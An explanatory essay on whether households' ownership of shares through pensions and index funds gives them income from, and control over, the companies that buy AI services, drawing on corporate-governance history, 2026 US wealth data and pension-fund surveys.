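# Whether household ownership through pension and index funds ties companies' goals to human needs

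## The claim that savers own the companies, and the links it depends on

Many people who have never bought a share own small parts of large companies through a pension or an investment fund. Their employer takes a contribution out of each month's pay, a fund invests it, and the profits of the companies in the fund help pay for their retirement. Economists and lawyers have disagreed since the 1930s about how much power such owners have over the companies. The disagreement is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because companies and public institutions buy most AI services. Most of the work AI systems do therefore serves goals that organisations set, and it matters whether those organisations are accountable to anyone outside them for those goals.

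A common reassurance is that companies answer to households because households own them. The strongest version of the argument is that a company orders AI work to make a profit, and the profit belongs to its shareholders. Among the largest shareholders are pension funds, insurers and fund managers, which hold the shares for ordinary savers. If directors neglect the owners, the owners can replace them or sell their shares. A company's aims can therefore be traced back to people even when no private person asked for the work. If AI took over so many jobs that wages dwindled, households would still have an income, because profits would have grown and would belong to them. The argument relies on existing property rights and company law, so it does not require companies to be benevolent or governments to pass new laws.

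The argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that company profits reach households as dividends, pensions and rising share values (the *income link*). The second is that households' wishes shape companies' goals through votes, investors' private talks with managers and the choice of directors (the *control link*). Evidence that profits reach some households does not show that those households influence companies' goals.

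### Shares, index funds and pensions

A share gives its holder a claim on a company's profits and, usually, a vote. The claim is on what remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Shareholders receive some of this money as dividends, which are cash payments, and some through buybacks, in which the company buys shares from holders who want to sell, so that each remaining share represents a larger fraction of the business. Profit that the company keeps and invests can raise the share price. Shareholders vote to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, and on a few large matters such as mergers. They do not run the business, and they normally have one vote per share, however many people own it indirectly.

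An index fund holds every company on a published list, usually in proportion to market value (the share price times the number of shares). If a company makes up 2 per cent of the list's value, 2 cents of every dollar in the fund go into it. The fund charges low fees because nobody there has to judge whether each company is well run. For the same reason, it does not drop a company for behaving badly, and it sells its whole stake only when the company leaves the list.

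Pensions connect savers to company performance in two different ways. In a defined-contribution plan, the saver has a pot of money that rises and falls with the market, and whatever is in it at retirement is the pension. In a defined-benefit plan, the employer promises an income, often a fraction of salary for each year worked, and a fund invests to meet the promise. That pension does not normally rise when companies do well. Instead, the employer has to pay in less after good years and more after bad ones, so in practice much of the shareholder's gains and losses go to the employer or, for public employees, to taxpayers.

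A pension need not involve owning companies. *How Peter Drucker Revolutionized Canada's Public Sector Pension System* (Ambachtsheer, 2022) reports that the Ontario teachers' fund once held its entire portfolio of 15 billion US dollars in non-marketable provincial debt, so the teachers' pensions gave them no stake in any company. After a reform in 1990, the fund moved into a global mix of assets, and it later persuaded its sponsors to make inflation protection depend on the fund's financial health. That change passed a small part of the investment risk to the teachers, so their promised pension income came to depend partly on how the fund's investments performed.

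### Following 100 dollars

Suppose a worker contributes 100 dollars from a paycheck to a defined-contribution pension plan. The plan is the *asset owner*. It holds money for savers, its *beneficiaries*, and hires others to invest it. The plan puts the 100 dollars in an index fund that an *asset manager* runs for a fee. The largest managers of such funds are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known together as the Big Three.

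Suppose the companies in the index are worth 50 trillion dollars and one of them, a heavy buyer of AI services, is worth 1 trillion. The fund puts 2 of the worker's dollars into that company. The company's register of shareholders lists the fund or a bank acting for it, but not the worker. The asset manager usually casts the votes at the annual meeting. If its funds together hold 8 per cent of the company, it casts 8 per cent of the votes. The worker's 2 dollars account for one part in 500 billion of the votes, and the manager decides how to vote that share unless it offers savers a choice.

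Profit then flows back to the worker. Suppose that the companies in the index earn 5 dollars a year for every 100 dollars of market value. They pay out 1.50 as dividends, spend 1.50 on buybacks and keep 2 to invest. The manager deducts a fee of perhaps 5 cents and reinvests the remaining 1.45 of dividends for the worker. If all goes well, the buybacks and the retained profit are reflected in the value of the fund. Almost all the profit has then come back to the worker, and nobody had to know what the worker wanted the companies to do. In a defined-benefit plan, the same 1.45 would have gone into the common fund and left the worker's promised pension unchanged.

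### Berle and Means, Drucker and the split in ownership

The idea that ownership has two separable parts comes from *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. Means had already set out the distinction in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). An owner in the customary sense has *powers* over an enterprise and *interests* in it, meaning grounds to expect a benefit from it. The same person usually had both, so people did not distinguish them. But a child who inherits a business has the interests and almost none of the powers, which belong to a guardian who has few of the interests. Means proposed identifying who controls a corporation by finding out who can actually select its board.

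Some large corporations of the time were controlled by people who had invested little in them. In 1925 the car maker Dodge Brothers issued common stock without votes, and only one-fifth of its common shares carried the right to elect directors. The bank Dillon Read controlled the 130 million dollar company with an investment of less than 2.25 million. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid of holding companies, each controlling the next, to control eight large railroads with assets of over 2 billion dollars on an investment of less than 20 million.

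Berle and Means wrote of a revolution, but their own data showed a smaller change. Cheffins (2018) points out in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation* that they classed only 88 of the 200 largest American companies as under management control, and had direct evidence of dispersed shareholding for just 21 of the 88. A government inquiry using figures for 1939 found no centre of ownership control in 61 of the top 200. Dispersed ownership became widespread only after the Second World War. Institutions have since acquired most of the dispersed shares, and in theory a few of them acting together could put pressure on a company's executives. Cheffins judges that they mostly remain passive, and that index funds reinforce this passivity because they emphasise simplicity and low cost.

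In *The Unseen Revolution* (1976), the management writer Peter Drucker argued that American workers were coming to own American industry through their pension funds, which he called pension fund socialism. Readers who cite him for the idea that workers own the companies tend to leave out what he said about control. He wrote that pension funds had about a third of equity capital and that their arrival made the divorce of ownership from control "final", because trustees saw themselves as investors looking for good returns and did not want to sit on boards or supervise managers. He wanted professional directors independent of management, and board members who would represent the new owners. Kirkus Reviews described employees as "the new owners (if not the managers)", and Bruce-Briggs, in *The New Investors*, doubted that the capital was "worker-controlled" in any real sense.

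In *Pension Fund Socialism*, the economist Jean-Luc Migué argues that the problem Drucker described does not exist, because shareholders discipline managers by selling. Small investors don't need to study a company's decisions. If managers waste money, investors sell, the share price falls, and rivals inside and outside the firm try to take the managers' places. Migué argues that pension funds should make this work better. By Drucker's account, 1,000 to 1,500 large corporate funds dominated the capital market, and each had more at stake, and so more reason to gather information, than any of the roughly 25 million individual shareholders.

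This is a good reply to the charge that managers can help themselves, and it defends the income link. It is a weaker defence of the claim that companies answer to savers. An index fund cannot sell out of a company that is still in its index, so the spread of index investing has put a growing amount of money outside the mechanism Migué relied on. Selling also conveys very little, because it can punish a manager who loses money but puts hardly any pressure on one who makes money in ways savers would object to if asked.

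Fifteen years after the book, Drucker put institutional investors' share of the common stock of large American businesses at close to 40 per cent in *The Governance of Corporations*, and reported that public employees' funds were no longer content to be passive. But he also acknowledged, in a passage collected in *The Daily Drucker*, that even the largest American pension fund owns far too little of any one company to control it.

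### Either link without the other

A saver in an index fund is in much the same position as the child in Means's example, entitled to the benefit but without the power. People can also have a say without receiving the profits. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests converting the core AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies with a social purpose and collective ownership. The public could then influence the laboratories' goals, but no one would receive dividends from them.

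Others have tried to give savers a say as well as the income they already had. The Wilson Quarterly's *Pension Fund Socialism* describes two schemes. In the mid-1970s Rudolf Meidner of the Swedish Trade Union Confederation proposed that large companies issue new shares each year, worth about 20 per cent of their profits, to union-controlled funds. Sweden enacted only a diluted version. The British writer Richard Minns later favoured giving employees or their representatives 51 per cent of the seats on pension funds' management and investment committees. Such schemes would be unnecessary if owning shares through a pension already gave savers control.

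There is some evidence that pension funds can earn less when savers have more say in them. Ambachtsheer cites two studies of American public pension funds, in which 55 per cent of board members hold their seats through some form of election or because they hold a state or local office. The larger the proportion of such members, the more underfunded the plan and the lower its returns. Canadian funds, whose boards are at arm's length from politics, did better: the ten largest earned about 9 per cent a year over a decade, against 7 per cent for the 25 largest American ones. These are correlations, and they group members whom savers elected with state treasurers who may have other concerns, so they do not show that giving savers more say lowers returns. They do show that a fund can earn very good returns for its members while giving them little say. The Ontario teachers' fund gained complete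 control of Canada's largest listed property company by buying it, but the teachers' federation had agreed not to interfere in the fund's strategy.

### The claim in the debate about AI

In the argument about AI, the savers' claim serves mainly as a reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the economy produces what people want because it needs them as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of American GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI replaces that work, wages stop being the main way people get money. Their spending then has less influence on what the economy produces, and strikes and boycotts lose their force. Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system rebels, because firms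 that keep humans in charge of every decision would lose ground to firms that do not.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, has summed up the usual economic objection as "everyone owns index funds", meaning that if profits replace wages, people will live on profits. Tom Davidson, who has argued the point with him, adds that people could have AI systems invest for them.

Kulveit and colleagues allow for part of this objection. They describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people still benefit from growth through capital ownership or state payments and may be rich by present standards, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions and command a growing share of resources. The income link holds in this outcome, but the control link fails. As a point about income, the index-fund objection therefore counts mostly against their harsher scenario, in which people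 struggle to afford necessities. Answering the milder one would require showing that shareholders steer the companies they own.

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander (2016) imagines an economy in which both links have failed. The essay begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers are supporting families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football. Then, for sound commercial reasons, algorithms replace the inventor and the chief executive, and robots replace the workers. An automated investment fund takes over the shares. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing without serving any person's needs.

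Alexander offers a toy case of an economy that has lost its human owners: one company turns steel into mining robots, another turns mining robots into steel, and they trade with each other forever. But he doubts that much of the economy would come to look like this, because some human has to put money into the first company, and if that company invests in others, the chain of ownership should still end in people, whom he calls "stockholders of last resort". He is unsure of this step and names three ways it could fail. A loop might form by accident. With a hundred layers of companies between an owner and a mine, small distortions at each layer could add up to a large one. Somebody might deliberately endow an entity that answers to no one, such as an automated charity for mathematical research.

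That last possibility could arise even if property law keeps working. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons, pledge their earnings to charity and pay only small dividends to their original backers. Stock indices then track human prosperity less and less closely as robots increasingly serve other robots. So a rising index should reassure savers only while people hold the claims behind it.

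### Needs, and wants weighted by money

Even if both links worked perfectly, so that every dollar of profit reached a household and every company did what its shareholders wished, companies would serve the wants of owners in proportion to what they own. A household with a million dollars in shares would count a thousand times as much as one with a thousand dollars, and a household with no shares would not count at all. Human needs are not distributed this way, since a family without a pension fund needs a warm house as much as a family with one.

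The difference matters most where companies' profits raise other people's costs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose data centres raise every household's electricity bill by 1,000 dollars a year, and the same boom adds 1 per cent to share values. A household with a million dollars in shares gains 10,000 dollars that year and pays 1,000, while a household with no shares pays the same 1,000 and gains nothing. Shareholders who vote in their financial interest will choose more data centres, and the control link will have worked as intended.

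Wealth can also lead companies to serve wants that are hardly needs. Alexander imagines an economy so productive, with so few people to serve, that it fetches glacier water from Pluto for the very rich. Every company in that supply chain would still answer to a human owner. How closely such an economy would match the population's needs depends first on how widely the population holds the shares.

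## How much of the stock market ordinary households own

The income link can carry profits only to people who hold shares, and in the United States a small part of the population holds most of them. The Federal Reserve estimates every quarter what households at each level of wealth own. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest tenth had 88 per cent of the shares and mutual funds that households held outside pension plans (Liverance, 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American*), and the richest 1 per cent had 51 per cent (Peck and Phillips, 2026, *AI wealth effect*). The 40 per cent of households between the median and the top tenth had 11.4 per cent (Federal Reserve, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*), and the poorer half had 0.6 per cent. Total wealth is less concentrated, as *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) shows.

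| US households, ranked by wealth | Share of equities and mutual funds outside pensions | Share of all household wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 51% | 32.5% |
| Next 9% | 37% | 36.4% |
| Next 40% | 11.4% | 28.8% |
| Poorer half | 0.6% | 2.3% |

The 88 per cent figure overstates how concentrated the ownership of listed companies is. According to the notes to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, "corporate equities" include stakes in privately held corporations, which ordinary savers mostly cannot buy, while pension rights are counted in a separate category. The quarterly figures are also extrapolated from a 2022 survey of families. Liverance gives a fairer figure of about 82 per cent for the richest tenth, calculated from the Fed's 2025 survey, which also counts shares in retirement accounts.

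### Families with shares and families without

The same survey, which the Fed published as *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), measures how many families own any shares. Beren (2026) reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* that the proportion rose from 53 per cent in 2019 to 58 per cent in 2022, then fell to 56 per cent in 2025. The other 44 per cent of American families own no shares, even through a fund or a retirement account.

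Many of those who do own shares own very little. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports that the typical holding in the bottom half was $12,600 in 2022. If companies earn $5 a year for every $100 of market value, as in the earlier example of the worker's pension contribution, that holding earns $630 a year, or about $12 a week.

Only 19 per cent of families own individual company shares outright. Their median holding was worth 30,000 dollars in 2025, but the average was 524,300 dollars because a few very large portfolios pull it up.

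Although more households now own stock, those between the median and the top tenth own a smaller share of the market than they did in 1989. They held 17.2 per cent of equities and mutual funds in 1989, 21.2 per cent in 2002 and 11.4 per cent in the latest figures, according to the same Federal Reserve series. Their share fell by almost half after 2002, as workplace investment plans and cheap index funds became common. Their holdings still grew in dollars because the whole market grew so much, but richer households' holdings grew faster.

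The boom of 2026 followed this pattern. Household equity holdings, including those in funds and defined-contribution pensions, rose from 63 trillion dollars to 74 trillion in the second quarter, which Peck and Phillips describe as part of the largest quarterly gain in wealth on record. Liverance puts the rise in shareholdings at 45 per cent of the country's annual disposable income. Between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, the poorer half's holdings outside pensions grew from 318 billion dollars to 374 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%*. Those of households between the 90th and 99th percentiles grew from 20.8 trillion to 24.0 trillion, according to its *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th*.

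The poorer half's holdings grew slightly faster, by 18 per cent against 15 for the richer group. The United States has over 130 million households, so the average gain was roughly 850 dollars for a household in the poorer half but roughly 270,000 dollars for one in the richer group. A family with 850 dollars more in shares has benefited from the AI boom, but not enough to make up for a lost job.

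### Who holds the rest of the market

On 30 June 2026, American households directly held 52.1 trillion dollars of the 123.7 trillion dollar American stock market, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *American Households Own More of the Stock Market Than at Any Time*. That was 42.1 per cent, the highest proportion since 1998. They held another 21.9 trillion through mutual funds, defined-contribution pensions and insurance products. Other owners held the rest, about 50 trillion.

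| Holder of US corporate equity, mid-2026 | Trillion dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US households, directly | 52.1 | 42% |
| US households, through funds, pension accounts and insurers | 21.9 | 18% |
| Foreign investors, defined-benefit funds, and other institutions | 49.7 | 40% |

If anything, the household rows overstate what families own. The Fed's household sector includes charities and university endowments, and the total includes private corporations, which households mostly own. American families probably own less than 60 per cent of listed companies.

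Retirement accounts hold a good part of families' money. At the end of 2025, individual retirement accounts, which Americans open themselves or fund with money from an old employer's plan, held 19.2 trillion dollars, according to the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body. Defined-contribution plans held 13.9 trillion a few months earlier, and defined-benefit funds held 12.6 trillion, according to 401(k) Specialist's *IRAs, 401(k)s, Drive Growth in U.S. Retirement Assets*. These sums all include bonds and cash. Even if the defined-benefit funds held only American shares, they would own only about a tenth of the market, so foreigners probably hold the largest part of the remaining 40 per cent.

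Some of the foreign money belongs to ordinary savers too. In the Netherlands most employees belong to an occupational pension fund, and the country is replacing promised pensions with ones that depend more directly on investment returns. Australian employers must pay 12 per cent of wages into each worker's retirement account, so someone who has never held a job gets nothing from the superannuation system. Norway's state fund owns around 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. No Norwegian has an account in it, but the government spends part of the return through the national budget, so even Norwegians who have never saved anything benefit from American profits through public services.

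Most people in the world have neither arrangement. About 2 billion people work informally, usually without an employer who contributes to a pension, and few of them have a funded pension. Many people who do not work also lack one, as do many whose state pension is paid from current taxes. People without a funded pension do not have the income link that American or Dutch employees have.

### Following 100 dollars of profit

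If listed American companies pay out 100 dollars in dividends and buybacks, and the money is divided according to the ownership figures above, about 40 dollars go to foreigners, defined-benefit funds and other institutions. The other 60 go to American households. The richest tenth of households owns 82 per cent of the shares held by households, so it receives 49 of those 60 dollars.

The poorer half of households own more through pensions than directly. They hold 5.2 per cent of the wealth in defined-contribution plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%*. If they receive 0.6 per cent of the 42 dollars that go to direct holdings and 5.2 per cent of the 18 dollars that pass through funds, pensions and insurers, they get 25 cents and 94 cents, or a little over 1 dollar in all. This overstates their share, since some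 of the 18 dollars flow through ordinary mutual funds, of which they own very little. About 10 dollars remain for the households in between.

| Recipient | Out of 100 dollars paid out |
|---|---|
| Richest tenth of US households | 49 |
| Next 40% | 10 |
| Poorer half | 1 |
| Foreign investors, defined-benefit funds, other institutions | 40 |

An average household in the richest tenth therefore receives more than 200 times as much as an average household in the poorer half. The calculation leaves out taxes on dividends and capital gains, which the government can spend on anyone. It also assumes that each group owns a representative mix of stocks, which may overstate what the poorer groups receive if richer investors hold more of the fastest-growing companies.

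### Why a promised pension hardly moves with profits

A defined-benefit plan might promise a teacher 2 per cent of final salary for each year worked, regardless of share prices. A teacher who retires after 30 years on a salary of 70,000 dollars would receive 30 times 2 per cent of 70,000, or 42,000 dollars a year.

The teacher receives 42,000 dollars whether share prices rise or fall, because the fund's sponsor, the state government, absorbs the gains and losses. Suppose the fund owes its members pensions worth 100 billion dollars and has 80 billion in assets, half of it in shares. The state must fill the 20 billion gap, which it does by paying 1 billion a year for 20 years (ignoring interest). If share prices rise by 20 per cent, the assets grow to 88 billion, the gap shrinks to 12 billion, and the state's annual payment falls to 600 million. If prices fall by 20 per cent, the payment rises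 to 1.4 billion.

Government plans hold $9.5 trillion of the $12.6 trillion in American defined-benefit funds. Taxpayers therefore bear most of the investment risk and receive most of the gain, in proportion to the taxes they pay and the services they use. A parent with no savings may benefit when the state has more money left for schools. This is a kind of income link, but it depends on how legislators spend the state budget. Members bear some of the risk in plans that share it with them, such as the Ontario teachers' fund, and in plans so short of money that the sponsor cuts promised benefits.

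### The best case for the income link

Household ownership is real despite these figures. About 70 million Americans are paying into 401(k) plans, the standard defined-contribution plan of private employers, according to InvestmentNews' *ICI*. The Investment Company Institute (2026) calculated that more than three-quarters of households near retirement had a workplace pension or an individual retirement account in 2022. Households' claims on these plans are legally enforceable, and a defined-benefit pension can be worth more to a retiree than volatile shares because it does not follow the market.

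Workplace plans also spread ownership further than private investing does. The poorer half's share of defined-contribution wealth is 5.2 per cent, almost nine times their share of equities outside pensions. Much of this saving requires no confidence in the stock market and no decision to buy, because contributions are invested automatically each payday. Ehsan reports that at one large plan provider 63 per cent of workers kept all their savings in a target-date fund, which holds mostly shares when the saver is young and moves into bonds as retirement approaches.

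Age also accounts for part of the inequality. A 25-year-old nurse with a new pension account and a student loan belongs to the poorer half, but may own several hundred thousand dollars of shares at 60. Liverance gives some evidence of this pattern. In 2025, 21.5 per cent of all American families had a net worth of at least 1 million dollars, compared with 32.3 per cent of families headed by someone aged 55 to 64. A single year's figures therefore exaggerate how unequally people hold wealth over a lifetime.

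Even allowing for differences in age, stock ownership is too concentrated to support the claim that savers in general own the companies. A family needs 3.46 million dollars to be in the wealthiest tenth of families aged 55 to 64, compared with 2.54 million among all families, so wealth also varies widely within that age group. Pensions narrow the gap less than one might expect from the number of members. Households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of wealth, fewer than one in a hundred, hold 10.6 per cent of defined-contribution pension wealth, twice as much as the whole poorer half, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th*.

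### What happens when profits replace wages

This concentration has mattered less than it might for most families, because they live on wages. According to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, capital's share of national income in rich countries has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent. Wages made up the rest, and they are spread much more evenly than stock ownership. Trammell makes the comparison with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for ownership of public companies.

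Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain the difference by pointing out that everyone has exactly one brain to hire out, while a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to heirs. They expect AI that can do every economically valuable task to drive labour's share of income down steeply. Leaving taxes aside and combining AI services with other capital, their accounting comes down to a simple weighted average:

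*relative income = s × relative capital income + (1 − s) × relative wage*

Here *s* is capital's share of all income, and each "relative" quantity is a household's amount divided by the national average. As *s* approaches 1, the distribution of income approaches the distribution of capital.

A rough calculation shows how much capital's share of income, *s*, could matter to the poorer half of households. It assumes that all capital is distributed like company shares and that these households' average wage is half the national average. They then receive about 2 per cent of the capital income that goes to Americans, so their average capital income is 0.04 of the national average. Their average total income is 0.32 of the national average if *s* is 0.4, and 0.13 if *s* rises to 0.8.

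The poorer half need not become poorer in absolute terms. If output per household grows to 2.4 times its former level while *s* rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the poorer half has as much income as before, and more growth would leave it better off. This is the strongest form of the index-fund reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, and whether it succeeds depends on how much growth automation brings. It cannot succeed for the 44 per cent of families who own no shares, unless they have other capital or receive transfers, because they have no holdings to grow.

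Owning a home may not make up for owning few shares. Trammell notes that about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, and argues that an ordinary house contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy. He expects automation to raise the value of company shares but to add little to the value of cheap suburban homes. If he is right, families whose savings are in their homes will share less in the growth than their total wealth suggests.

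### Schemes to spread ownership

Governments could widen the income link by giving people capital or by taxing capital and distributing the proceeds. Growiec and colleagues survey the proposals, which also include permits for robots, state-issued computing power and taxes on AI services. They conclude that two can lastingly reduce inequality once machines can do all the work: universal basic capital, which gives everyone an ownership stake, and a universal basic income that governments finance from capital taxes and raise in line with capital income. In their model, the share of income going to physical capital, such as computers and robots, keeps rising towards 100 per cent, so a scheme that changes neither who owns that capital nor who receives its returns affects a shrinking part of the economy.

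The United States has begun giving children a small stake in the stock market. Under a 2025 law, the federal government puts 1,000 dollars into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028, and the money goes into a fund that tracks an index of American shares. With about 3.6 million births a year, four years of deposits come to about 14 billion dollars. That is about 0.01 per cent of the market, so all these children together would receive roughly 1 cent of every 100 dollars that companies pay out to shareholders. Continuing the scheme until the first children turned 18 would raise that to about 5 cents at today's market value. Relatives may also add money, which richer families can do more easily, so the accounts could reproduce some of the inequality they are meant to reduce.

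A public wealth fund could have a much larger effect. Alaska already runs one on oil revenue and pays residents an equal dividend each year. Suppose a national fund came to own 10 per cent of every American company, diluting all existing holders equally, and paid its income to all households in equal amounts. Of the 100 dollars in the earlier example, 10 would go through the fund. The poorer half of households would receive 5 of those, raising their total from about 1 dollar to 6. The next 40 per cent would go from 10 dollars to 13, while the richest tenth would drop from 49 to 45 and the foreign and institutional holders from 40 to 36.

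Such a fund would need shares worth more than 12 trillion dollars, over 800 times the four years of children's deposits. One way to build it without buying shares on the market is Rudolf Meidner's Swedish plan, in which companies issue new shares to the fund. If companies earn 5 per cent of their market value and each year issue shares worth a fifth of their profits, the fund gains shares worth 1 per cent of the market a year and owns a tenth of the market in about 11 years. Existing shareholders, including pension savers, would bear the whole cost, and the fate of Meidner's plan suggests they would resist strongly.

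## Whether savers are asked what they want, and what they say

Before savers can influence a company, the fund that holds their shares has to know what they want. Few funds ask them. Those that do mostly use surveys (Bauer and Smeets, *Eliciting Pension Beneficiaries' Sustainability Preferences*, 2021), and the board still makes the decision.

An American worker with a 401(k) plan picks from a short menu of funds that the employer has approved. Hart, Landemore and Zingales point out in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (2026) that the index fund on that menu is often the only cheap way to diversify, so a worker who dislikes how the fund votes has no comparable alternative. Most Dutch employees must join the pension fund for their industry and cannot leave it.

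Members of some American public pension funds elect part of the board. *The Singular Role of Public Pension Funds in Corporate Governance* (2026), by the law professors Jill Fisch and Jeff Schwartz, describes how three funds are governed. Members of CalPERS, the $500 billion fund for Californian public employees, elect six of its 13 board members, and members of the Texas state employees' fund elect three of six. In New York State, one elected official, the comptroller, makes the investment decisions for over a million members. Members who elect trustees still do not instruct them on particular companies.

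### Why trustees look to returns

The main American law on private pensions, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, requires trustees to act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries" and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits. Trustees generally take this to mean financial benefits, because the plan exists to pay for retirement. State funds and mutual funds tend to follow the same rules though they are not required to, according to *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017).

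A trustee who reads the law this way does not need to consult savers, because every saver prefers a larger pension, other things being equal. The rule also protects savers from trustees who would like to spend other people's pensions on their own causes.

Economic theory gives the rule some support. In 1930 the economist Irving Fisher showed that owners with different plans for their money can still agree on what a company should do. Suppose a company can pay out 100 dollars today, or invest the money and pay out 110 dollars next year with certainty, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A young saver is happy to wait, but a retiree needs the money now. The retiree should still want the company to invest, because 110 dollars next year is worth about 104.76 dollars today (110 / 1.05). She can get that sum immediately by selling her shares or borrowing against them. Both owners do best if the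 company maximises its market value, and its managers don't need to know either owner's plans. Economists call this the separation result, because the company's investment decision is separate from its owners' spending plans.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Owners must be able to borrow and lend freely, markets must put a price on every risk, and the company must be too small to affect the prices it faces. The company must also affect its owners only through their wealth. Hart and Zingales note that a General Motors shareholder who also buys cars may prefer lower prices to higher profits, and one who works there may prefer higher wages. A saver who owns the whole market may also have a financial reason to curb harms that one company does to others.

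Milton Friedman made a similar separation in his 1970 article on the social responsibility of business, arguing that companies should make as much money as law and ethical custom allow and leave shareholders to support the causes they care about. This works well for charity, since a shareholder can give away her own dividend as effectively as the company could, and she can choose the cause.

### When owners would vote for less profit

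Hart and Zingales argue that Friedman's division of labour fails when the activity that earns a company's profit also causes harm. One of their examples is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, which mass shooters have used. A shareholder who dislikes this could spend her share of the profit on gun control, but stopping the sales might be more effective.

They illustrate the general point with a company that can earn 100 dollars cleanly, or 150 dollars while causing 60 dollars of pollution damage to other people. If repairing the damage costs 60 dollars, its owners face these choices:

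| | Profit | Cost of repair | Left for owners | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company stays clean | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Company pollutes, owners do nothing | 150 | 0 | 150 | 60 |
| Company pollutes, owners repair the damage | 150 | 60 | 90 | 0 |

Owners who would want to repair the damage should prefer the company to stay clean, because avoiding it costs them 50 dollars and repairing it costs 60. Other owners care about the damage less than about their own money. If an owner gives a dollar of harm to strangers the weight *w*, compared with 1 for a dollar of her own, she votes for the clean option when

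*w > (profit from polluting − profit from staying clean) / harm*

Here the threshold is 50 / 60, or about 0.83, so she has to care about strangers almost as much as about herself. If the pollution did $300 of damage, the threshold would fall to about 0.17, and a mildly concerned owner would vote against it. If it did only $50 of damage, the threshold would be 1, and the owners would lose nothing by taking the profit and paying for the repair themselves, as Friedman recommended.

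In 2022, the charity Oxfam asked shareholders of Pfizer and Moderna to vote for sharing the companies' COVID-19 vaccine patents with African countries. The proposals won 27.3 per cent of the votes at Pfizer and 24 per cent at Moderna. According to Hart and colleagues, sharing the patents would have saved more lives than donating the extra profit from keeping them, because money buys fewer vaccines at monopoly prices than at cost.

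Selling shares does not work as well as voting in this model. Suppose a clean company is worth 100 dollars, and a bidder offers 120, planning to pollute and earn 150. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she sells even if she would have voted against pollution. No bidder would gain from paying 150 dollars for a polluting company and cleaning it up, because it would then earn only 100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift", but add that American law now makes such takeovers harder.

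Shareholders agree much more about money than about guns or pollution, and their votes on many issues can produce inconsistent decisions. Hart and Zingales concede that if shareholders differ enough, maximising market value may be the best workable goal. Another objection is that managers might blame poor results on ethical concerns. A shareholder vote reduces this danger because managers no longer choose the cause. Owners who care only about profit can also reject the proposal, as Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* explains.

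Competition is a harder problem. If the clean company has higher costs, a polluting rival may take its customers, and the owners will have given up profit without reducing pollution. Hart and Zingales leave open what shareholders should do in that case.

Even a perfect shareholder vote would not represent the people who suffer the harm, who would count only as far as the owners care about them. Votes are also allotted by shares, so among American families, the richest tenth would have most of the votes. The argument does show that a fund has to ask its savers what they want, because it cannot work this out from the fact that they like money.

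### What Dutch savers chose

Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, the pension fund for Dutch shop workers, has asked its members several times what they want and promised to act on the answers. In 2018 it let them decide whether to add a fourth United Nations development goal, responsible consumption and production, to the three it already raised in talks with companies. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets, in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (2021), report that 67.9 per cent voted for the addition, 10.8 per cent voted against and the rest had no opinion. The researchers randomly described the fourth goal to some members as something to add and to others as something to leave out, but the wording made no difference to the result.

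The fund kept its promise and held talks with 568 companies in 2019, up from 394 in 2018. It also moved about 7.5 billion euros of shares towards companies that did well on the four goals, a shift that 74.4 per cent of members had favoured in a separate, non-binding question. When the fund explained these changes to members in 2020, 56.5 per cent supported the extra talks and 77.1 per cent supported the shift in shares.

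This is better evidence than an ordinary survey because members knew the result would bind the fund. But only 14.8 per cent of them expected the fourth goal to lower returns, and 42.5 per cent did not know what it would do. Among the 208 people who expected lower returns, 58 per cent still voted for it. That suggests a real willingness to give up returns, but the group is small. Members were also voting only on a modest extension of an existing policy.

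Only 6.7 per cent of the 24,776 members the fund invited took part. They were older and better paid than the membership as a whole. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets found that such people were less inclined to support sustainable investing, so these differences probably did not inflate the result. Green voters were overrepresented by 4.9 percentage points compared with the national election.

### An assembly of savers, followed by a vote

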